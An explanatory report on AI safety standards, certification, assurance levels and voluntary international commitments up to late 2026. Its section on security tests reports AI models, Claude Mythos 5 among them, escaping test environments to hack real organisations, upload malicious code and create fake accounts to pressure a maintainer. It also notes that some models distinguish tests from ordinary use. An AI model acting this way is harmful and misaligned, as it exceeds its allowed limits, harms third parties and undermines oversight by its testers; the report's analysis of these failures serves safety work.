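# International standards and levels of assurance for AI safety

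## What are standards, certification and levels of assurance?

A standard is a published document, agreed within a recognised body, that sets requirements or methods for repeated use. Engineers and regulators use standards to state how safe a lift, a pacemaker or an aircraft has to be, and how to test it. Certification is an independent body's statement that something meets a standard. A level of assurance is a defined grade of confidence in a claim, such as that a machine is safe, and it depends on who the examiners were, how much they examined and what methods they used. For artificial intelligence (AI), governments, companies and standards bodies have produced many statements of principle and several standards for how organisations should manage AI, but few internationally agreed documents on how safe an AI system must be, how to test that, or how much confidence to place in a passed test.

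### Principles, guidelines, standards and laws

A principle states a goal. For example, the UK's framework for regulating AI includes the principle that AI systems should "function in a robust, secure and safe way", which gives a developer nothing to measure. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes principles as the "what" and standards, together with techniques for checking AI systems, as the "how". A best-practice guideline is closer to the "how" because it gives advice on doing something well, but it contains no requirements against which anyone could judge compliance. A standard contains requirements, or a method precise enough for two laboratories to repeat. A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it.

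The line between guidelines and standards is less clear in practice. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2022) reproduces the definition in the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which says a standard is a document from a recognised body that provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics" and with which compliance is not mandatory. The agreement calls a mandatory document a "technical regulation". Under that definition, a document can have an official standard number and still be a guideline in the stricter sense, as with ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risk, which has the word "guidance" in its title. The difference matters because a guideline sets no requirements that an organisation can fail to meet, and the UK government has said that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

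Standards are voluntary until a law or a contract makes them binding. The *JTC 1 Standards and Regulations Summary report* (2023), from ISO/IEC JTC 1, the main international committee for information technology standards, distinguishes two ways a law can refer to a standard. The law may cite the standard with no legal consequence, or it may cite it as a favoured way to comply, so that anyone who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law (a "presumption of conformity"). In the second case the standard is still voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show compliance some other way, usually at greater cost and with less certainty. The European Union's "harmonised standards" work like this. A legislature can also require companies to follow a named standard.

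A contract can also make a standard binding, without legislation. A hospital that buys scanning software can write a standard into the purchase agreement, and the supplier must comply once it signs. Large buyers can spread a standard widely this way. *AI governance and standards* (2025), from the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, recommends that governments put existing standards into their procurement rules instead of writing their own technical requirements. The paper also notes that a standard cited in a regulation can explain how to meet the regulation but cannot extend it. Citing a standard therefore cannot make a regulation cover a risk it omits.

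### What a standard can be about

A bicycle helmet can illustrate the three kinds of standard that matter most for AI safety. A test-method standard specifies the height from which the laboratory drops the helmet, the surface it hits and the instrument inside the dummy head, so that two laboratories testing the same model get about the same result. The pass mark comes from a product-performance standard, which limits the shock that may reach the head.

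A management-system standard sets requirements for how a company is run, rather than for the helmets it makes. ISO 9001, the best-known example, covers quality management, including whether the factory deals with complaints, traces faulty batches and trains its inspectors. A well-run factory can still make a helmet that fails the drop test if the design is poor. An ISO 9001 certificate is therefore weak evidence that any particular helmet would pass the test, but decent evidence that the factory's helmets will be consistent.

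All three kinds of standard apply to AI. UK government guidance illustrates this with a bias audit, which checks whether an AI system's inputs or outputs are unfair to some people. A management standard covers the organisation's processes for preventing bias. A test-method standard covers how to measure it. A performance standard would set how much bias is acceptable in a system that someone wants to put into use. For performance, the guidance lists the same two documents as for measurement, and one of them is a technical report, which standards bodies use for background material such as the state of the art. It seems that no separate document set a threshold in early 2024. The guidance does list a management-system standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which ICC calls the "cornerstone" of the field.

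### Who writes standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva, are private, non-profit bodies. According to ISO/IEC's *Using and referencing ISO and IEC standards to support public policy*, each country can have only one member in each organisation, and every member has one vote. Members may be government agencies, private associations or a mix of the two, so a country's vote does not necessarily reflect its government's position. Technical committees draft the standards. The two organisations share a joint committee, JTC 1, for information technology, including AI.

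The standards this process produces are not binding on their own. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) describes IEC publications as "recommendations for international use", which national committees undertake to apply as far as possible.

Europe's regional standards bodies, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, hold their members to a stricter rule. Members must adopt each European standard unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Adoption can take only a few months. ISO and IEC published the vocabulary of conformity assessment in May 2020, CEN and CENELEC issued it as a European standard in June, and it was a Slovenian standard by September, according to the copy from Slovenia's national standards institute, SIST's *Conformity assessment* (2020). The same copy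 lists members from 34 countries, including Switzerland, Turkey and the United Kingdom, so European standards are also adopted outside the EU.

National institutes such as the British Standards Institution and ANSI represent their countries in the international bodies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, also develops its own AI documents. Among professional and industry groups, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) writes standards through volunteers, and smaller consortia work on single problems, such as how to label the origin of digital images. ICC counts hundreds of private organisations that develop information technology standards, of which relatively few work on AI.

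A standard records what a committee of informed people, who often have a stake in the outcome, could accept. Their agreement does not prove that the standard is accurate or that a product meeting it is safe enough. IEEE states in the front matter of its standards that it does not independently test or verify the accuracy of the information in them.

### From requirement to certificate

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". Conformity assessment means demonstrating that a product, process, person or company meets its requirements. It includes testing, inspection, audits and certification. Testing means following a set procedure to determine a characteristic of whatever is being assessed.

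For the helmet, the standard sets a limit on the shock, the laboratory drops the helmet and reads the instrument, somebody reviews the readings and decides whether they meet the limit, and somebody issues a statement that they do. An audit, in this sense, needs requirements set before it begins, because otherwise the auditors do not know what information to collect. An outside expert who spends a month probing an AI model and reports the findings may do valuable work, but it is not an audit unless the requirements were set in advance.

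Who does the checking matters as much as what they check. ISO/IEC sorts the possibilities by the assessor's interest in the result:

- Self-assessment, or first-party assessment, is the work of whoever makes or provides the thing. Hiring a consultant does not change this. If the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control, the result is still a self-assessment.
- Customer assessment, or second-party assessment, comes from someone with a user's interest in the thing, such as a buyer who inspects a supplier's factory. ISO/IEC also puts consumer organisations here, and regulators acting to protect consumers.
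- Independent assessment, or third-party assessment, comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest either.

The final statement of conformity is called a declaration if the maker issues it and certification if an independent body does. ISO/IEC notes that such a statement does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee. Certification bodies can repeat their checks to keep a statement valid, which they call surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw it if the product no longer meets the requirements. This is routine for a helmet whose design stays the same for years, but when a developer updates software every few weeks, it is hard to say what the original certificate still covers.

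ISO does not certify companies, although people often call them "ISO-certified". ISO's *How to become a certification body* explains that independent and largely private firms check companies against ISO 9001 and issue certificates under their own names. The companies they certify usually pay them, which is a reason to check the firms as well. This check is called accreditation, and it is a formal finding that a certification body or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. A helmet laboratory's accreditation is direct evidence about the laboratory but only indirect evidence about the helmets it tests.

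Accreditation also allows certificates to be accepted abroad. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts test results or certificates issued in another, so a manufacturer need not repeat the same test in every market. Accreditation bodies support this by evaluating one another. Since 1 January 2026, the worldwide arrangement has been run by Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which replaced two bodies, including the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) (IAF, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations*, 2025). The UK's accreditation service, UKAS, describes the aim as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

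Acceptance "everywhere" is still an aspiration. The arrangement gives a regulator grounds to trust a foreign laboratory, but in its announcement the IAF still asks regulators to write the arrangement into their own laws, and a regulator that has not done so may be free to insist on a local test. Mutual recognition also depends on countries having a common requirement to certify against. If two countries set different limits, a trustworthy certificate of compliance with the first country's limit does not certify compliance with the second's.

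### How safe, and how sure

ISO/IEC/IEEE (2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a UK government advisory body, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. People may trust a system that does not deserve it and be exposed to harm, or distrust one that does and miss its benefits. Assurance is meant to match trust to trustworthiness by supplying evidence.

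The definition also ties assurance to a claim, which must be narrow to be usable. An earlier edition of the same standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2019), treats a claim as a true-or-false statement that some property stays within stated limits, for a stated time and under stated conditions. "This model is safe" is too broad because it states no limits, time or conditions.

An integrity level grades how reliable a safety function must be, based on the harm its failure could cause. This is separate from how good the grounds are for claiming that the function is that reliable. IEC's 2005 introduction to functional safety gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Lifting the cover cuts the power and applies a brake. A hazard analysis determines that the brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 mm, and that the blade must stop within one second. A risk assessment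 then determines how reliably the safety function must do this. It needs a higher integrity level if the operator would lose a hand in a failure and lifts the cover many times a day than if the operator would get a bruise and lifts it less than once a month.

Suppose that the maker of the blade machine sets a strict target of at most one brake failure in 1,000 lifts, and offers as evidence twenty successful lifts in the workshop. This evidence is weak, because a brake that failed on one lift in ten would still get through twenty lifts without a failure about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). To be 95% confident of meeting the target from such trials alone, the maker would need about 3,000 lifts in a row without a failure, and even that figure assumes that lifts in the workshop resemble lifts on a factory floor with a worn brake and a hurried operator. The machine's stated integrity level is high,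 but its level of assurance is low. A machine could also have a modest target, such as one failure in ten lifts, and overwhelming evidence that it meets that target.

The two ideas are easy to confuse, partly because the standards themselves use the same words differently. In the IEC's scheme for industrial safety systems, a safety integrity level specifies the reliability that a safety function requires (IEC, 2022). The 2019 vocabulary from ISO, IEC and IEEE instead defines an integrity level as a "degree of confidence" that the system meets its claim, and notes that the relevant communities do not agree on what "integrity" means here. The ideas also overlap in practice, because a higher integrity level calls for more rigorous engineering, which produces more evidence. In a mature industry, one grade can therefore roughly stand for both. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering*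 (2023) notes that suppliers and buyers use integrity levels in their agreements, and a buyer who specifies a high one generally expects equally thorough documentation.

That expectation depends on engineers knowing which methods produce the required reliability. The IEC warns that even ordinary electronic safety systems are so complex that testing all their possible behaviour is impossible in practice. An AI developer can set a strict target, such as that its model must almost never help a user build a weapon, and then support its claim to meet that target with two weeks of testing by its own staff. A level of assurance would grade how well that testing supports the claim.

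## What have countries and companies agreed on AI safety so far?

By the end of 2026, standards bodies had published several international documents on managing and testing AI, and governments and companies had signed a series of voluntary commitments on its most serious risks (weapons, hacking and loss of control). None sets a common limit on how dangerous an AI system may be. The standards describe in detail how a company should organise its work, while the commitments are short and leave most of the detail for later.

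Four questions help to compare agreements on AI safety: whether each one sets a threshold that a system could fail, specifies a test method, requires an independent check, and binds anyone. In many countries, the rules for passenger lifts do all four.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Organisations that want their handling of AI certified usually seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO/IEC (2023) calls the world's first standard for an AI management system. The standard requires an organisation to set a policy for AI, make people responsible for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and keep improving how it handles them. An annex adds 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Certification is voluntary and an accredited body carries out the audit, according to the same paper. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a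 surveillance audit every year.

The certificate is evidence that an outside auditor found that this process met the requirements, but not that any product is safe, because each organisation decides for itself how much risk to accept. Suppose two companies sell chatbots that answer questions about medicines. One company accepts one dangerous answer in every 1,000, and the other accepts one in every million. Both can hold the certificate if they have documented how they chose the figure, put someone in charge of it and monitored the results.

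*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also says that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organization has a documented, audited process for finding and treating risks, not that a particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes a similar point about AI that controls physical machines, such as robotaxis. The standard contains no technical security levels for the parts of such a machine, so the paper proposes adding a separate technical diagnosis to each audit finding.

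The certificate still has some value. A company with no process for finding risks will probably miss more of them, and an auditor who returns every year can notice when a company stops following its own procedures. However, a frontier developer may release several models between visits. Anyone relying on a certificate should also check its scope, since an organisation can limit its management system to some of its activities.

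ISO and IEC have also set requirements for the auditors, in ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025). The standard adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems and is meant to make their audits competent, consistent and reliable. It gives buyers more reason to think that certificates from two different auditing firms mean the same thing, but it doesn't expand what the certificates cover.

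ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives a method for assessing how an individual AI system affects people, society and the environment. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that companies can't be certified against either standard. A company can therefore get a certificate for its management process, but not for how well it applied the risk guidance to a given model.

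European standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, and SIST (2026) has published the Slovenian edition. Adoption alone does not give anyone a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI law. The same bodies have written a separate standard for that law, EN 18286, which Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* dates to summer 2026.

### Standards for safety functions and for testing

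Engineers who work on industrial machinery are used to numerical safety targets, and ISO and IEC have started to extend this approach to AI. Their technical report TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) covers three situations. In the first, AI performs the safety function itself, as when a camera system stops a robot arm because it detects a hand. In the second, a conventional safety function, such as a fixed limit on the arm's speed, guards equipment that AI controls. In the third, engineers use AI tools to design a safety function that contains no AI.

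TR 5469 describes the risks and the available methods but doesn't require anyone to use them. According to Nemko, a testing and certification company, it serves as a basis for a later document, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. DIN, the German standards institute, says the first part of TS 22440 covers requirements for processes, methods, techniques and architectures, for use with existing functional-safety standards. ISO/IEC registered that part as a project in May 2024. National bodies finished voting on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. The text can still change after that stage.

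Even a finished TS 22440 would be most useful where an engineer can say exactly what counts as a failure, such as a robot arm not stopping before it touches a person's hand. It is much less clear how to apply this approach to a general-purpose model that might help one of its millions of users plan a cyberattack.

One of the main published documents on testing is TS 42119-2, from November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It builds on an existing series of software-testing standards and helps testers choose methods that suit the risks of their system. This is useful for a single team, but it seems that two teams could both follow it and choose different tests. Nobody could then compare their results the way one can compare results from two helmet laboratories.

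ISO/IEC is developing more specific methods. TS 42119-7 will give guidance on red teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find a system's weaknesses. ISO/IEC registered the project in April 2025. Singapore has proposed TS 42119-8, on testing generative AI. Ahead of an April meeting of more than 35 national bodies, EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) described it as the first international standard of its kind. The draft treats safety as one part of quality and covers red teaming and the interpretation of results. In mid-2026 ISO/IEC still listed it as a new project under development.

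According to its title, TS 42119-8 covers only systems that take in text and produce text. It may leave out much of what AI agents do, such as running commands, opening accounts and changing files on other people's computers.

### What companies have promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are one of the oldest agreements on AI safety and the one that goes furthest on risk thresholds. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that defined when the severe risks of its models would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

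The commitments are weak because each company sets its own thresholds. One company could set its threshold at a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, and another at a model that helps a trained biologist make one, and both would have kept the commitments. Each company also judges whether its own model has crossed the threshold, and needs to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

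The G7 countries took a different approach, relying on publicity. At their request, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) built a framework for organisations to report how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, a list of 11 actions for developers of advanced AI that the G7 launched in 2023. Reporting is voluntary and covers seven themes, from risk evaluation to marking the origin of AI-generated content (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026, *Inside AI risk management*). Version 2.0 of the framework, launched in late May 2026, combines tick boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one carries it out.

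Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, compared with 25 published in 2025. In these reports, organisations describe their own practices. If a company ticks the box for red teaming, readers learn that it says it does red teaming, but not necessarily how hard the testers tried or what result would have stopped the release.

On 29 September 2026, US President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies agreed to set up internal controls and to work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether the controls worked. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the auditors' reports.

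Unlike the Seoul and Hiroshima documents, the accord gives a definite role to someone outside the company. But an audit needs requirements set in advance, and the accord seems to let each company write its own controls. An auditor could then confirm that a company follows its controls without finding out whether they are strict enough. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that it is not legally enforceable, although the accord's text leaves room for later laws. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to.

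Earlier in the year, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) had concluded that no mechanism existed for confirming that AI companies' safety claims were accurate or that their practices met relevant standards. The accord might start to change this, depending on how much the auditors can see and whether anyone outside the companies' boards can read their findings.

### The Paris Declaration

On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems. France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. On 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced a longer document, which Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents as a set of three "strategic commitments".

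The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards and test methods. The priorities are misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols and stress-test results.

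Under the heading of responsibility, the signatories promise independent evaluation and strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to install mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

The remaining commitment is about information sharing and early warning. The signatories see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in quickly telling one another about serious ones. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

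Several of these promises are weaker than they first appear. In the full text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that allows little outside testing now could argue that it already complies. The promise of strict compliance has no effect in a country whose authorities have neither written nor recognised a standard for frontier models. The signatories recognise the value of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help, but they do not commit to creating one.

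The promise to establish a common evaluation framework is probably the most important part of the declaration, and it implies that none existed in November 2026. The signatories intend to build on existing work, and they name the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This network began in November 2024 under another name and connects government bodies that test AI, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its members have tested some of the same models together to compare their methods. The declaration mentions the role the network "can play" in making results more comparable across countries. Testers can use the network to work out a shared method, but it does not certify models or set a pass mark.

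The Dutch government's copy of the declaration lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Other counts exist because the list was still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies (the tenth being Japan's Sakana AI) and four civil-society bodies, and states that the declaration remains open to new endorsements. The wording also differs slightly. The French and Dutch copies include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian copy does not, perhaps because Canada published an earlier draft.

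Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. xAI and Chinese companies are also absent from the list of signatories. Google, Meta and xAI had all signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they were willing to make some public commitment. Rugaber and colleagues report that the United States and China had also agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Stanciuc notes that the Paris text contains no shared risk limits, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is too weak.

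Measured against the four questions, the main documents look like this:

| Document | Threshold? | Test method? | Independent check? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | No; each organisation sets its own | No | Only to obtain a certificate | Only through a contract or law |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | No | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | No | No; covers how auditors work | Applies to the bodies that check | On certifiers, if accreditors require it |
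| TR 5469 (2024) | No | Describes methods | No | No |
| TS 22440 (draft) | Not final | Not final | Not final | Not in force |
| TS 42119-2 (2025) | No | Helps testers choose one | No | Only through a contract or law |
| TS 42119-7 and 42119-8 (in development) | Not final | Intended | Not final | Not in force |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Yes, but each company sets its own | No | No; "as appropriate" | No |
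| Hiroshima framework 2.0 (2026) | No | No | No | No |
| White House accord (2026) | No | No | Yes, of each company's controls | No |
| Paris Declaration (2026) | No | Promised | "Where appropriate" | No |

### The security tests that reached real systems

In 2026 several developers discovered that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four such cases. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

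Other developers' models also hacked outside organizations. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a case during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Indian Express reported in September that Google had also confirmed a case (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). In late September, OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website during testing, according to Euronews (*AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026).

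*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. It had run the test with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

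Testers could guard against configuration errors by blocking all outside connections by default and confirming before each run that the block works. If a test needs the internet, someone has to decide which sites the model may reach, watch what it does there and be able to stop it immediately. The AISI result suggests that testers should not rely on the model to hold back once it learns that a target is real.

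No internationally agreed guideline appears to have covered any of this for AI models. The most likely place for one was the red-teaming specification, TS 42119-7, which seems to have been in development when the incidents happened. ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, comes close, with a control on keeping development, test and production environments separate. A careful reading of that control might have prevented the configuration errors. But its main purpose is to stop unfinished software from disrupting an organisation's own live systems, and ordinary software does not search for a way out of the test environment and then attack a third party's server.

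The Paris signatories addressed part of the problem. They promised shutdown mechanisms that also cover models in training and internal use, where such tests usually take place, and they recognised the value of sharing information about "AI control incidents". They did not agree on how to isolate a test. The shared repository of red-teaming protocols could eventually include rules for this, but they would have to be written first.

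### Are there already enough standards?

One could object that AI already has plenty of standards and that the real problem is getting organisations to use them. ICC's advice on procurement comes close to this view, and the number of standards gives it some support. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), China's market regulator announced on 24 November that the country had led work on 78 international AI standards. Of these, 29 cover general subjects such as data governance, security and trustworthiness, and 49 apply to particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing.

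Adoption does lag behind publication. *LAAF* (2026) finds little evidence that organisations have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, since accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. Wider use would give auditors experience and let buyers start to find out whether certified companies have fewer failures. The configuration errors in the security tests also fit the objection fairly well, because engineers already knew how to separate a test network from the internet.

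However, the Chinese count is weaker evidence of work on safety than its size suggests. A good standard for smart water management may contain nothing about testing a model for dangerous capabilities. The announcement does not give the standards' titles, separate published standards from drafts, or indicate how many set a limit that a system could fail to meet. The item most relevant to the risks of current models is a guideline on generative AI that China developed with several other countries. It addresses deepfakes and "poisoning", or tampering with the data a model learns from. The regulator calls it the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI, so international work on that subject had only recently begun.

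Wider use of the existing documents would also not settle the most important question, which is when a government should refuse to allow a model. If every frontier developer obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, filed a Hiroshima report and hired an outside auditor, governments would know much more about how developers work. But they would still have no agreed test for measuring a model's ability to break into well-defended networks, and no agreed level of that ability at which to refuse the model.

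## Why is so little agreed in detail?

Governments and developers still lack common tests and common limits for several reasons. They lack common tests mostly because evaluators can't yet reliably measure how dangerous a general-purpose model is. Setting limits is mostly a political problem, because someone has to decide how much risk the public should bear. Slow committees, concentrated knowledge and worries about liability probably make both problems worse. Rivalry between states is probably the main reason governments have made so little binding.

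### What auditors and testers report

*Going pro?* (2025), by Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, provides some of the most detailed evidence from practitioners. It is a joint study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the researchers held 15 semi-structured interviews with auditors of algorithms, people who test models for outside clients, experts from standards bodies, and firms that train or certify auditors.

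The interviewees agreed most on the need for consensus-based standards, but they said no universally accepted set existed. Some worked from ISO or IEEE documents or from particular regulations. Many used the AI Risk Management Framework, which is guidance from the US standards agency NIST and not a formal standard. The interviewees did not agree on who should write something better, and participants from several organisations suggested that their own was best placed to lead.

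Interviewees were also critical of ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard. One auditor said that a company could meet some of the standard's criteria "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". Another interviewee said that a generic standard leaves the assurance provider to decide what is acceptable, so two firms auditing the same bank could reach different results. Some thought a weak standard was better than none because it would build momentum, while others feared that audits would become a symbolic exercise and discredit the profession.

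Fifteen interviews can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Many interviewees sell audits or training, and clear standards would help their business. The participant list identifies only two people specifically as model evaluators, so the findings probably apply better to audits of hiring software than to tests of frontier models.

In research by the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, assurance providers repeatedly said they wanted strong regulation and universally accepted standards. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising the UK government's 2025 plan for the assurance market, notes that it is unclear what standards AI assurance should meet. At that time UKAS, the national accreditation service, had not accredited the existing certifications for AI assurance.

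### There is no settled way to measure the danger

A committee can standardise a helmet test because engineers agree on how to measure a shock. Groves and colleagues report that methods for checking narrow predictive AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are also reasonably well established.

General-purpose models are much harder to test. A model can answer the same question differently on different days, or when the spelling changes. It also has too many uses for anyone to test them all, and a test result may no longer hold after the model is updated. Tests for these models may also be of limited use for AI agents. One practitioner estimated that the methods for evaluating agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

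In tests for dangerous capabilities, a failed attempt does not show that the model can't do the task. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a test network each time it tries. A laboratory that gives it 10 independent attempts has an 18% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰), while a laboratory that gives it 100 has an 87% chance. The two laboratories could easily report opposite results about the same model.

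A standard could fix the number of attempts a model gets at a test task, but it would also have to fix the instructions, software tools and computing budget. Criminals can use better tools and a larger budget than the standard allows for. A model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when several actions are possible, are even harder to measure, partly because some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

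Measurement therefore explains much of the lack of detailed agreement, but bias audits show that an agreed measure would not be enough. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and prescribes a metric, the impact ratio. The auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects a group by the highest rate for any group. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Several interviewees in *Going pro?* criticised the law, and one pointed out that the metric ignores accuracy. A tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1, even though it would be useless to the employer. The law also sets no minimum ratio that a tool must reach.

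Measurement also can't explain the lack of an international guideline on isolating hacking tests, which requires no new science.

### Standards take years and models take months

ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. Anthropic released a new Claude Opus model about every three months in 2025: Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. At that rate, a developer would release around a dozen models while a committee wrote one standard. ISO/IEC registered its planned specification on red teaming before any of those three models came out, and it was apparently still in development more than a year later.

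The delay matters because tests go out of date. A set of hacking exercises may separate strong models from weak ones when the committee starts work, but be easy for all of them by the time the standard appears. Auditors also find keeping up with changes in AI capabilities one of their biggest challenges, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, a summary of the UK plan by an accountants' institute.

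A standard does not have to describe particular models or exercises. A helmet test can remain useful for decades while the helmets change. A committee could require testers to record how many attempts they made, with which tools and at what cost. It could leave the exercises to an annex that a smaller group updates every few months. Testers could have used the recording rule in 2023, and it would still be useful now.

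Standards committees can also be slow in fields that change much less from year to year than AI does. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a group concerned with AI standards and was interviewed for *Going pro?*, points out that the revision of Europe's cement standard has dragged on for over a decade. He attributes the late arrival of Europe's AI standards partly to the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and partly to requests for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art", which is the measurement problem again.

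The difference in speed explains why detailed tests arrive late and would need constant revision, but it explains much less well why nobody has written down the parts that change slowly.

### Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable

Even perfect measurements would not settle where to put a limit. Suppose every laboratory agreed that releasing a certain model would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, an average of 100 deaths a year, but would also speed up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives a year. Some people would release it because, on average, it would save more lives than it would take. Others would refuse because society might not recover from such an attack, or because the victims never agreed to the risk. An engineer on a standards committee has no special authority to choose between these views.

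Goodman (2023), in *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box*, makes a similar argument about the EU's draft AI law. Borrowing a phrase from Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, he says that developers face "hard normative questions", which involve trading off competing interests or choosing between readings of a disputed concept. His example is a medical AI tool. Almost everyone agrees that it should work for patients of every background, but to check this, the developer needs data on all those groups, which may mean collecting more private information. How representative the data must be, and how much loss of privacy is worth it, are not technical questions.

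Goodman contrasts this with toys and explosives, for which he thinks European standards have worked well. The risks from these products are mostly physical injuries, which are easier to count than harms to people's rights. Writing before the law was final, he predicted that the European standards bodies would leave the hard questions open.

Standards committees routinely make value judgements. The shock limit for a bicycle helmet, for example, implies that some injuries are acceptable. But a helmet committee has years of accident data and can roughly follow the level of risk that the public already tolerates, and cyclists choose to ride. There is no comparable record for AI-assisted biological attacks, and most of the potential victims would not be the developer's customers.

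The existing agreements fit this explanation well. At Seoul in 2024, companies promised to respect risk thresholds, but each could choose its own. In September 2026, national leaders proposed an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but they didn't name any thresholds. If heads of government avoid setting thresholds, it is not surprising that technical committees do too. If a committee did set a limit, I expect people would object that nobody had elected its members.

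### The knowledge is in a few companies

The people who know most about a frontier model usually work for its developer. Groves and colleagues note that outside assessors are more independent than internal teams but understand the systems less well. ICAEW reports that the UK government found limited access to information and a shortage of skills to be serious obstacles for assurance firms. A committee writing a test standard would want to know which earlier tests missed problems, but companies hold most of those records.

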